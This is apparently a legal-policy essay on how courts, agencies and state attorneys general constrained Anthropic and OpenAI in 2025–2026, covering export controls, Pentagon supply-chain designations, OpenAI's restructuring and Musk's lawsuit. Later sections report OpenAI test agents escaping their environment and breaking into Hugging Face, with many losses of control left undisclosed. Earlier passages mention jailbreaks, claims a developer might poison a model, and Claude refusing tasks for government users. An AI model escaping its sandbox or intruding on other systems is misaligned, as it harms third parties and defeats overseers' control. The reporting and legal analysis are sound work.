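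Lawyers call this kind of notice an "is informed" letter, because the Commerce Department privately informs one company that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. The breadth of this letter was unprecedented. It also covered providing access to a model, as well as the model itself. The inclusion of access matters legally because Commerce had earlier advised cloud companies that letting foreign customers run software remotely is not ordinarily an export of the software.

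The government did not publish the letter, and Just Security at first guessed that Commerce had used its powers over weapons of mass destruction. *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, on Cyber Security News, later identified two other sources of authority. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a Commerce regulation allows the department to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an export will reach certain countries' military intelligence services. The regulation matches Lutnick's stated reason. He feared that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models, according to a Reuters report cited by Kim (2026) in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*.

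Both sources of authority are open to dispute. The 2018 act requires the government to identify emerging technologies through an interagency process with a public comment period. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was necessary, according to S&P Global (2026). He may be right about the military-intelligence regulation, which does not require one, but that regulation is aimed at foreign spies and is an awkward basis for blocking civilians in countries such as Canada.

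A judge might never have reached these questions. The 2018 act exempts most Commerce actions under it from the APA's judicial review provisions, so Anthropic could not have brought the usual claim that the decision was arbitrary. It could still have argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers. A Chinese textile company tried this in *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), after Commerce restricted exports to it over alleged forced labour. The D.C. Circuit considered the argument but thought it would probably fail, because the company could not show that the department had violated a clear statutory prohibition. Anthropic could probably have brought constitutional claims too. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to read a statute as barring such claims unless Congress had made that intention clear.

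Neither Anthropic nor anyone else appears to have sued over the controls. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Commerce first authorised release to specific trusted partners and then dropped the licence requirement on 30 June. The controls had lasted 18 days. In its dispute with the Pentagon that spring, Anthropic had waited 17 days for a preliminary injunction, which is quick for a federal court. At that speed, a lawsuit filed on 12 June would have restored the models about a day before Commerce did. A later lawsuit would probably have been moot unless Anthropic could show that Commerce was likely to impose similar controls again and lift them before a court could rule.

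### The argument that this was licensing

For those 18 days Commerce fitted the definition of a licensing body, since Anthropic needed its permission to keep a model on the market. Officials decided which partners could have the models first and when everyone else could. In one respect the company was worse off than an applicant under a licensing statute, because it had no published test to meet and Commerce had no deadline to answer. Just Security warned that one-off private directives leave industry and the public uninformed about the threat. In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

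There are good reasons not to call this a licensing system. The letter covered only foreign access, so Anthropic could have kept serving Americans if it could reliably identify them. It also came after the release, and no other developer received a similar order. But other developers could expect the same treatment. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter to Lutnick dated 18 June, the Office of Rep. Liccardo wrote that the action concerned a single model but appeared to be a significant new use of export-control powers, with consequences for the wider industry.

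The government had a serious security case for acting. Officials were worried about reported "jailbreaks", ways of getting round the safeguards that stop a model from helping with illicit activities. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and common to other models, but the same flaw is more dangerous in a model that is better at hacking, and the government was discussing how to use Mythos for cyber defence. A senior official told Fox Business that the company had been unwilling to address the problem and had lost the administration's trust (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). If officials believed that foreign spies could exploit the models within days, they could not wait for Congress to write a statute.

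This argument justifies speed more than secrecy, since a statute could let an agency suspend a model immediately and then require the agency to explain its decision within a week. Outsiders also could not judge the official's account of Anthropic's conduct, because the official was anonymous and the government had published no evidence.

OpenAI then limited its launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. This was even harder to challenge than the letter to Anthropic, because when a company agrees to a request, there is no order for a court to set aside. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) notes that Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein had titled their analysis of the June order "AI Governance by Phone Call". The order's voluntary framework makes such requests look normal. How voluntary they are depends on what a company expects to happen if it refuses, and OpenAI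 had just seen a rival lose its two newest products.

Those threatened by officials over their speech can sue. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court let the gun-rights group sue a New York official who had allegedly pressed insurers to stop doing business with it because of its views. To bring a similar claim, OpenAI would have had to show that it faced coercion and that officials were targeting protected speech. Its customers would have struggled to establish standing. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Court held that social media users who blamed federal pressure for the removal of their posts lacked standing, mainly because they could not show that the government, rather than the platforms' own judgement, was likely to cause them further harm.

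### The Pentagon's two designations

The Pentagon's action against Anthropic led to a fuller legal test, because the company sued within days. The military had used Claude since 2024 on terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, and both sides began arguing their case in public.

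*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes what followed. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide services. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump wrote on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

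The formal documents, issued the following week, invoked two statutes. Section 3252 of title 10, the military code, lets the defence secretary exclude a risky supplier from national security systems. Section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, gives agency heads a similar power over information technology. Only the D.C. Circuit can hear challenges to section 4713 decisions, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March, one there and one in San Francisco.

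Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March. In her opinion, reproduced as *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, she wrote that the government's conduct was "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". Government lawyers had already retreated from Hegseth's boycott by telling her that contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, as the law firm Wiley recorded in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. However, they would not agree to an order blocking the boycott.

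On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation, leaving Anthropic protected against only one of the two. In the order, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during an active conflict.

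### Judge Lin's August judgment

By August the government had to defend its actions with the few documents behind them. Its whole rationale was in a four-page memo dated 2 March, three days after the president and Hegseth announced their decisions. Emil Michael, the official negotiating the contract with Anthropic, wrote the memo and warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation.

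Anthropic submitted evidence that once a model is running on the Pentagon's systems, the company cannot alter it, shut it down or see how anyone uses it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before deployment. The government did not dispute this evidence. It argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future model, but conceded that Claude was inherently no riskier than other companies' models. Its remaining claim was that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic.

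To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech. Judge Lin found that Michael's memo supplied evidence of motive, because it listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown.

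Government lawyers answered that Anthropic would have received the same designation if it had refused the contract terms silently, but Judge Lin did not accept this. The two restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave Anthropic a high-level security clearance and raised no supply-chain concern. The government had also argued that Anthropic might tamper with its models whatever the contract said, which implied that signing would not have removed the risk. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated the company, Michael told Amodei in an email about the contract, "I think we are very close here."

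She also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process. Unless there was an emergency, it had to give the company notice and a chance to respond before damaging its reputation and taking away its right to compete for federal work. Officials showed no emergency. A conversation might also have prevented the error about remote access, since Anthropic could have explained how its models work.

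The designation also failed under section 3252. Judge Lin read the statute as aimed at covert acts such as hacking, not open disagreements over contract terms. The statute also required Hegseth to determine that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, but the record contained only boilerplate on this. The Pentagon's own regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, the under secretary for research. That lapse falls under the *Accardi* doctrine, which requires agencies to follow their own regulations, and Judge Lin was not persuaded by the government's argument that the errors were harmless.

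Anthropic lost one claim, that the president had acted ultra vires. It had cited procurement statutes only in passing, and alleging that a president exceeded his statutory authority does not by itself raise a constitutional question. The loss had little practical effect, because the court could still stop agencies from carrying out the president's directive.

Judge Lin set aside the section 3252 designation, Hegseth's boycott and the orders that nine agencies had issued to stop using Claude. She made the injunction permanent and refused the government's request for a seven-day pause. The judgment did not oblige anyone to buy Anthropic's products. *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026) points out that the Pentagon could still decline to use Claude when making ordinary procurement decisions.

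### The D.C. Circuit's September ruling

Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the section 4713 designation, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

| | Section 3252, San Francisco | Section 4713, D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Actions under review | The directives of 27 February, the designation and the agencies' orders | The Pentagon's formal exclusion of Claude from its supply chain |
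| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, add malicious functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, add malicious functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| View of the record | A thin memo whose main claim the government abandoned | "Ample support" for a security risk |
| Reason for the designation | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term |
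| Due process | Notice had to come first, since there was no emergency | Prompt notice and a later chance to object were enough |
| Result | Designation set aside, with a permanent injunction | Designation upheld |

The statutes explain part of the disagreement. A contractor with a security clearance is certainly a "person", but calling it an "adversary" is a stretch. The majority read "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, without implying a bad motive, and "deny" to mean declining to allow. On this reading, Anthropic posed a risk because of "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", a passage quoted in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case.

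The courts also saw the facts differently. Judge Katsas stressed that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. Judge Lin had discussed refusals at the Centers for Disease Control, which happened because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. She also noted that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the military usage policy. Both points can be true, since a company may be unable to enforce its contract remotely and still have trained a model that sometimes refuses a soldier's request.

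The appeals court also relied on a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms permitted the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. The court thought this dispute had left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed. Judge Lin had evidence that an unnamed Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor about the operation, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. She therefore saw no sign of sabotage. The appeals court majority did not need to find sabotage, because it read the statute to mean that an unreliable supplier could be a risk even if it intended no harm.

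The courts' disagreement over free speech cannot be explained by differences in wording, because the same First Amendment applies in both. A government may usually stop buying from a supplier that rejects its terms. The legal scholar Michael Dorf argued in *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (Dorf on Law, March 2026) that punishing a company for refusing to be complicit in something is not automatically retaliation for speech. The D.C. Circuit took a similar view of the designation. But Dorf also saw evidence of a further motive, since the president had called Anthropic a "WOKE COMPANY" and Hegseth had denounced its "sanctimonious rhetoric".

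The two courts were judging somewhat different acts. Judge Lin directly reviewed the social media posts, which contained most of the hostile language, and a boycott that no statute authorised. The D.C. Circuit reviewed a narrower decision to keep Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain, which the failed negotiation alone could more easily explain. Even so, Hegseth made both designations at the same time, in the same dispute. If the press criticism was a substantial motive for one, it is hard to believe it played no part in the other. Judge Lin's account of the motive is more convincing because it explains why officials threatened a security designation when they could simply have let the contract end, which Anthropic had offered to help with.

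The due process rulings are also in tension. Section 4713 normally requires notice and a chance to respond before a designation, but officials can delay both if an urgent national security interest requires it. The D.C. Circuit was satisfied that the Pentagon had told Anthropic promptly and then heard its objections. Yet Judge Lin had relied heavily on the D.C. Circuit's 18 August decision in favour of Hesai, a technology company that the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". In that case, the court held that the government needed a particular reason for urgency to skip advance notice.

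### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Henderson disagreed with the majority about what Congress meant by a supply-chain risk. Using the same methods of interpretation, along with the statute's legislative history, she concluded that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". The word "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, and lawyers often read a general word in light of the specific words before it.

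She worried mainly about how broadly the majority's definition could apply. Under it, she wrote, a contractor becomes a risk if it is willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. Software licences usually contain restrictions, so many suppliers might qualify. An AI developer that publicly promised never to allow a certain use of its models would count as a security risk if it kept that promise.

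The best argument for the government came from the America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief on its side in the appeal. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* summarises the brief, which argued that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology can create an operational risk without intending sabotage. But that risk is a stronger reason to choose another supplier than to impose a designation that also keeps Claude out of other contractors' work for the Pentagon. The statute requires officials to find that no less intrusive measure, such as changing suppliers, is reasonably available. This requirement will not restrain officials much if courts accept their finding without supporting reasons.

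### The designation that remained

After the August judgment, an official said that the designation still stood. This could be legally true only of the section 4713 designation, because Judge Lin had set aside the other one and her order took effect immediately. Statements that do not name the statute cause practical problems. Lee and colleagues describe contractors receiving supply chain certification requests whose wording varied between contracting offices, and advise them to check both designations before signing.

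The outcomes of both cases could still change. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In California, the government's appeal against the March injunction had been on hold since April, and the final judgment probably made it moot. The government had 60 days from 27 August to file a new appeal. An appeal does not by itself suspend an injunction, so the agencies would have to keep obeying Judge Lin's order unless a court paused it.

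### Which conditions failed

The clause in the June order could not have protected Anthropic even if a court had been ready to enforce it, because export controls under another statute did not breach it. Developers who had hoped for a ban on licensing also lacked three of the six conditions, because the order's terms contained no definite prohibition, the president could withdraw them at will, and the order denied everyone a right to sue.

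Export-control law was a more substantial limit. It had legal status, Commerce could not repeal it, and Anthropic plainly had standing. But Congress had closed the ordinary route to court, leaving only claims that are hard to win, and any remedy would have come too late to be of much use. With GPT-5.6, enforcement failed at an earlier step because OpenAI, the only party with a realistic claim, had agreed to the request.

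All six conditions were met in the San Francisco case. The government complied with the preliminary injunction for more than five months, and the case shows that a court can enforce limits on the executive even when officials cite national security. In the Washington case, all six were arguably met too, but Anthropic lost because two judges thought the Pentagon had stayed within its powers. If they read the statute correctly, there was no breach to remedy. If Judge Henderson's reading was correct, the weak point was the condition that terms be definite, because "otherwise manipulate" was loose enough for a court to miss the limit Congress intended. Congress could settle the point by adding "maliciously" before "manipulate".

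In both episodes, limiting one power did little good while officials could use another to reach the same result. Commerce did not need section 3 of the June order, and the Pentagon could lose under section 3252 and still exclude Claude under section 4713. A licensing statute with three carefully written grounds for refusal would have the same weakness if Commerce could block a model on other grounds under export-control law. To prevent this, Congress would have to make the new statute the only law under which an agency may stop a model's release, or at least require the same reasons, deadlines and court review whichever power the agency uses.

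## Charitable purposes and state attorneys general: the OpenAI case

Charities have much less freedom than companies to change their missions, because the law commits their money and property to the purposes in their founding documents. OpenAI has been under this kind of limit since 2015, when its founders incorporated it in Delaware as a nonprofit. Very few people are entitled to ask a court to enforce the limit.

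### How a charitable purpose binds

A nonprofit corporation has no owners. It holds its assets for its stated purpose, and its directors have a duty to serve that purpose even when another use of the money looks better. In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), a California charity wanted to lease out its hospital and spend the rent on clinics for the poor. The clinics were charitable, but an appeals court held that the charity's founding articles committed it to running a hospital. Amending the articles would not have fully solved the problem, because California courts generally hold a charity's existing assets to the purpose for which it received them.

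An ordinary trust has named beneficiaries who can sue a dishonest trustee. A charity's beneficiaries are usually too numerous and too loosely defined to do this, so a state's attorney general acts for them. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charities in California, including those from other states that do business or hold assets there. Both attorneys general oversee OpenAI because it is a Delaware corporation with its headquarters in San Francisco.

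Restricting enforcement in this way saves charities from spending donations to defend against lawsuits by everyone who dislikes their decisions. It also makes enforcement of the legal limit partly political, because it depends on the priorities of the attorney general, an elected official in both states. A citizen who thinks a charity has betrayed its purpose generally cannot make the attorney general act.

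Insiders can sue in some cases. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), the California Supreme Court let a minority of a college's trustees challenge the majority's plan to teach conventional medicine instead of osteopathy. A later California statute lets any officer or director sue, as well as people with a contractual or property interest in the charity's assets and private citizens whom the attorney general authorises. The California Supreme Court held in *Turner v. Victoria* (2023) that a director who loses her seat after suing can continue the case. Otherwise, a board could end a lawsuit by voting out the director who brought it. But California wrote the statute for its own nonprofit corporations, so a Delaware nonprofit such as OpenAI could dispute whether it applies.

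A donor who makes an unconditional gift usually has no more right to sue than a stranger. A donor who attached specific conditions has a better claim, but has to prove what those conditions were.

### The certificate and the OpenAI Charter

OpenAI's legal charter is the certificate of incorporation it filed in Delaware. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work better than people, benefits all of humanity. The directors owe their duties to this mission, and an attorney general can ask a court to enforce those duties.

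The OpenAI Charter is a statement of principles that OpenAI first published on its website in 2018. In it, OpenAI promised that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The Charter is not part of the certificate, and nobody outside OpenAI had to approve it.

The certificate has legal force, but it is hard to enforce because its purpose is so broad that directors can defend most decisions as good for humanity in the long run. A judge would find it much harder to say that OpenAI had abandoned this purpose than that a hospital charity had stopped running a hospital. The promise in the OpenAI Charter is more specific but has little legal force of its own. A court might still use the Charter as evidence of how the directors understood their mission, especially if they ignored the promise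 without giving a reason.

California and Delaware gave the OpenAI Charter slightly more weight in October 2025. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires OpenAI's public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public benefit, to publish the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission." Delaware's summary of its own terms is a little stronger because it lists using those principles among OpenAI's commitments. California would have an easy case if OpenAI stopped publishing the Charter. But an attorney general who wanted OpenAI to stop competing with a rival would first have to persuade a judge that describing the principles amounts to promising to follow them. The judge would then have to decide whether the rival was safety-conscious and how close it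 was to AGI.

### The October 2025 agreements

Since 2019, OpenAI had run its business through a for-profit subsidiary that its nonprofit controlled. In 2024 it planned to turn the business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer oversee. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also investigated.

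Opponents wanted both attorneys general to stop the plan. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying in 2017 that "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders." A separate coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta in April 2025. OpenAI replied in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition rested on "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. By then, after pressure from both officials, the company had changed the plan so that the nonprofit would keep control.

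In OpenAI's restructuring, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI signed California's memorandum on 27 October 2025, and Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings announced a statement of no objection the next day. The attorneys general had bargaining power without a court ruling because either could have sued to block the restructuring.

The terms differ a good deal in how easily a judge could tell whether OpenAI had broken them.

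| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | Could a court identify a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them | Easily |
| Safety decisions | The company's directors consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits | With difficulty, because it depends on the directors' reasons |
| Safety committee | A committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a release, even of a model that passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds | Easily if OpenAI removed the power; hardly at all if the committee never used it |
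| Separate directors | Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors have no seat on the company's board | Easily |
| Information | Senior managers are available to meet California's officials quarterly, and OpenAI provides "timely information" | Easily for the meetings; less so for the information |
| Advance notice | California gets 21 days' notice of a change of control, a new company mission or a move out of state | Easily |
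| Young users | OpenAI continues "to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others" | Only if it stopped doing anything |

The nonprofit exercises its control through special shares called Class N. While it holds them, the company also needs its written approval to change the stated mission, sell major assets or create new voting shares for electing directors. The nonprofit's own board may give the shares up. California would then get 21 days' notice of the change of control, but the memorandum does not give the state a veto. Bonta would have to find a legal ground for objecting and ask a judge to intervene. Three weeks is tight but workable, since Anthropic got its first injunction against the Pentagon faster than that and the period does not start until OpenAI has supplied all the material facts.

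The safety committee has more practical power than most corporate committees. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend every meeting of the company's board but cannot be a member. The memorandum also requires a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. The company therefore cannot release a model over the committee's objection, even if its own safety framework would allow the release, but the memorandum does not specify when the committee should object.

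### What each state can do about a breach

California's memorandum of understanding with OpenAI is much closer to a contract than a promise on a company's website is, although lawyers often use that title for documents they do not intend to be binding. The people who signed it confirmed that they had authority to bind the parties, and the nonprofit accepted the jurisdiction of the San Francisco Superior Court. In return, OpenAI received Bonta's promise not to object to the restructuring. Neither side can end the memorandum without the other's written consent.

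The memorandum is weakest on remedies, since it sets no fine or other penalty. If OpenAI dissolved the safety committee, a judge could probably order the company to restore it, and that would be effective. But if the company's directors had approved a dangerous release to raise revenue, an order to consider only the mission next time would come too late. The nonprofit is the only OpenAI entity that signed as a party, so a court might also have to order the nonprofit to use its control over the company.

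California promised not to object on the condition that OpenAI had given accurate and complete information. If OpenAI had not, Bonta could argue that he was free to challenge the restructuring. But a judge would be reluctant to undo it once investors had bought shares and employees had been paid in them, so orders about OpenAI's future conduct are more realistic.

Jennings made OpenAI's commitments a condition of her statement of no objection. If OpenAI broke them, she could argue that the statement no longer bound her and sue the nonprofit's directors on behalf of its beneficiaries in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in company law. Delaware law also allows an attorney general to ask that court to revoke the charter of a corporation that abuses its powers, but few people would take that threat seriously over a minor breach such as a missed meeting.

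### What critics think the public lost

In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said the concessions would ensure that OpenAI used charitable assets for their intended purpose and gave priority to safety. But experts and advocates interviewed for *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*, an article by the news site CalMatters, said that the nonprofit would have nominal control and that the for-profit company could end up making the decisions in many ways.

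The overlap between the two boards supports this view. All but two of the nonprofit's directors may also sit on the board of the company it is meant to supervise. The memorandum requires these shared directors to take annual training on their separate duties, but the company's compliance officer helps provide it. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, had argued before the deal that the nonprofit was already a rubber stamp. It wrote to both attorneys general asking them to dissolve the nonprofit and move its assets to other charitable uses. That would have kept the money charitable but removed the only body legally required to put the mission above profit in everything it does.

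The restructuring narrowed that priority inside the business. The company's directors must ignore profit when they decide safety and security questions, but they may weigh it against the mission on other matters. Sharing the benefits of AGI widely is central to a mission about all of humanity, but a decision about prices or access in poor countries would not obviously count as a safety question. The nonprofit could replace the company's directors if its own directors disagreed with how they balanced profit against the mission.

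Critics also objected to the financial terms. Under the old structure, OpenAI capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the earliest investors, and anything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. The restructuring replaced the caps with ordinary shares. The nonprofit received about 26 per cent of them and a right to more if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years. By the time of Musk's trial in 2026, OpenAI's lawyers valued the stake at roughly $200 billion, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Whether the trade was fair depends on how valuable AGI turns out to be. If it is moderately valuable, the nonprofit might never have received anything under the caps. If it produces the enormous wealth that OpenAI's founders envisioned when they adopted the caps, the public will have given up a great deal.

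None of these critics could appeal against the deal, so they went back to Bonta. On 6 May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations, asked him to revisit it in light of evidence from Musk's trial. Russell reported for the Sacramento Bee that the coalition also complained about a contract to buy computing hardware from the chip company Cerebras, calling it "self-dealing" by OpenAI's leaders. This accusation would be easier for a court to decide than the broader complaint about OpenAI's mission, because judges have long experience of deciding whether a charity's leaders profited from its contracts. But the coalition needed Bonta to bring the case or authorise someone else to.

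### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later left its board, tried to enforce its mission as a private citizen. According to the Daily Journal, he had donated $38 million, and he accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of turning a charity into an $800 billion business. His lawyer compared this to a museum's gift shop taking over the museum and selling the Picassos.

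Musk's right to bring the case was in dispute from the start. The *First Amended Complaint* (2024) records that Musk had asked California's attorney general to join him as a plaintiff. The attorney general had not agreed, so Musk named him as a defendant, which is a procedural way to bring a necessary party into a case. OpenAI argued that Musk had no standing. In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal judge in Oakland, let the charitable trust claim go to trial and rejected an argument that Musk had lost his right to sue by donating through an intermediary. Her decision is encouraging for donors who attach conditions to their gifts, but it doesn't help people who never donated.

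Besides establishing standing, Musk had to show that his own gifts had created a trust with particular terms, whereas the attorney general can rely on the certificate, which covers everything OpenAI's nonprofit owns. Defence lawyers told the jury that Musk's gifts were not specific enough. OpenAI (2025) also filed counterclaims, which accused Musk of making a fake takeover bid to disrupt its plans and asked the court to stop him from interfering further.

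The *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) contained at least sixteen counts, but the jury considered only three: breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment, and a claim that Microsoft had helped with the breach. Musk sought more than $180 billion in damages, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and an order reversing OpenAI's for-profit conversion, according to Capital Brief.

After a three-week trial, the jurors decided against Musk on 18 May 2026 because he had sued too late. According to The American Bazaar, the cut-off date was 5 August 2021 for the charitable trust claim, three years before Musk filed the federal case, and 5 August 2022 for the unjust enrichment claim. For the claim against Microsoft, it was 14 November 2021, three years before he added the company to the lawsuit. Although OpenAI completed its restructuring in 2025, it had set up its for-profit arm and taken Microsoft's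 money in 2019, and the jury found that Musk had known about the conduct he complained of by 2021.

The nine jurors reached a unanimous finding in less than two hours, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The jury was advisory, so Judge Gonzalez Rogers could have rejected its finding. She adopted it immediately and dismissed the claims.

The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust or whether Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, as Musk claimed. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Fortune (2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers expected him to struggle there, because when the time limit expired was a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer. Appeals courts rarely overturn findings of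 fact. If Musk won on timing, he would probably have to return to the trial court to argue the merits.

His delay does not prevent the state from acting. California gives its attorney general ten years to sue over a breach of charitable trust, and an attorney general does not have to prove that any donor attached conditions to a gift. The 2025 memorandum is a bigger obstacle for Bonta, because in it he promised not to object to the restructuring. He can still challenge conduct after the deal, such as a safety decision that the company's directors made for profit.

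### California's lawsuit after the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI had a serious safety failure in July 2026, less than nine months after the memorandum. AI agents it was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. By then, California had both its ordinary powers over businesses and the special powers it had negotiated over OpenAI.

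States other than California and Delaware had only the ordinary powers. On 3 August, fifteen of their attorneys general wrote to Altman, warning that OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws (Iowa Department of Justice, 2026). They told the company to preserve its records and to stop certain internal hacking tests. The letter was not a court order, so OpenAI could refuse to stop the tests without being in contempt.

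Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). A subpoena is a legal demand for evidence that a court can enforce. On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court, the court that the memorandum names for disputes.

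In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleged that OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous and misled the public about its safeguards. OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta also accused the company of answering his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

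OpenAI has disputed parts of this account. A spokesperson told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the spokesperson also said the company had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The court has not yet ruled on the dispute.

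Bonta brought the case under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and under the law of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights the public shares. Neither claim depends on OpenAI's charitable purpose, so he could have brought both against a rival with no public mission. This is a marked change from September 2025, when he and Jennings told OpenAI that ensuring the safe deployment of AI was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that they would enforce it. Value the Markets' *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* reprinted their words.

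A claim that OpenAI misled the public is more practical because it requires no proof of what any director was thinking. To show a breach of the clause on safety decisions, Bonta would need evidence that the directors had put profit above the mission when they approved the tests, and they may never have discussed the tests at all. The safety committee's power to halt a release was also a poor basis for a claim, because the agents escaped before any release. The memorandum gives the committee authority over safety in development but does not require it to inspect every test.

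The memorandum's clause on information fits Bonta's complaints best. OpenAI had agreed to give his office timely information about its operations, and 80 losses of control seem important enough to count. OpenAI could answer that the clause concerns preparation for scheduled meetings and does not require it to report every incident. Bonta instead relied on subpoenas, which he could have issued without the memorandum, and says that even those did not get him full answers.

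The memorandum does not block the lawsuit. One clause preserves both sides' rights in any other litigation, so OpenAI cannot treat its 2025 deal as a general settlement with the state. Bonta could also bring a charity claim later if documents from this case showed that directors had neglected the mission. His other options include SB 53, California's statute on safety disclosures by AI developers.

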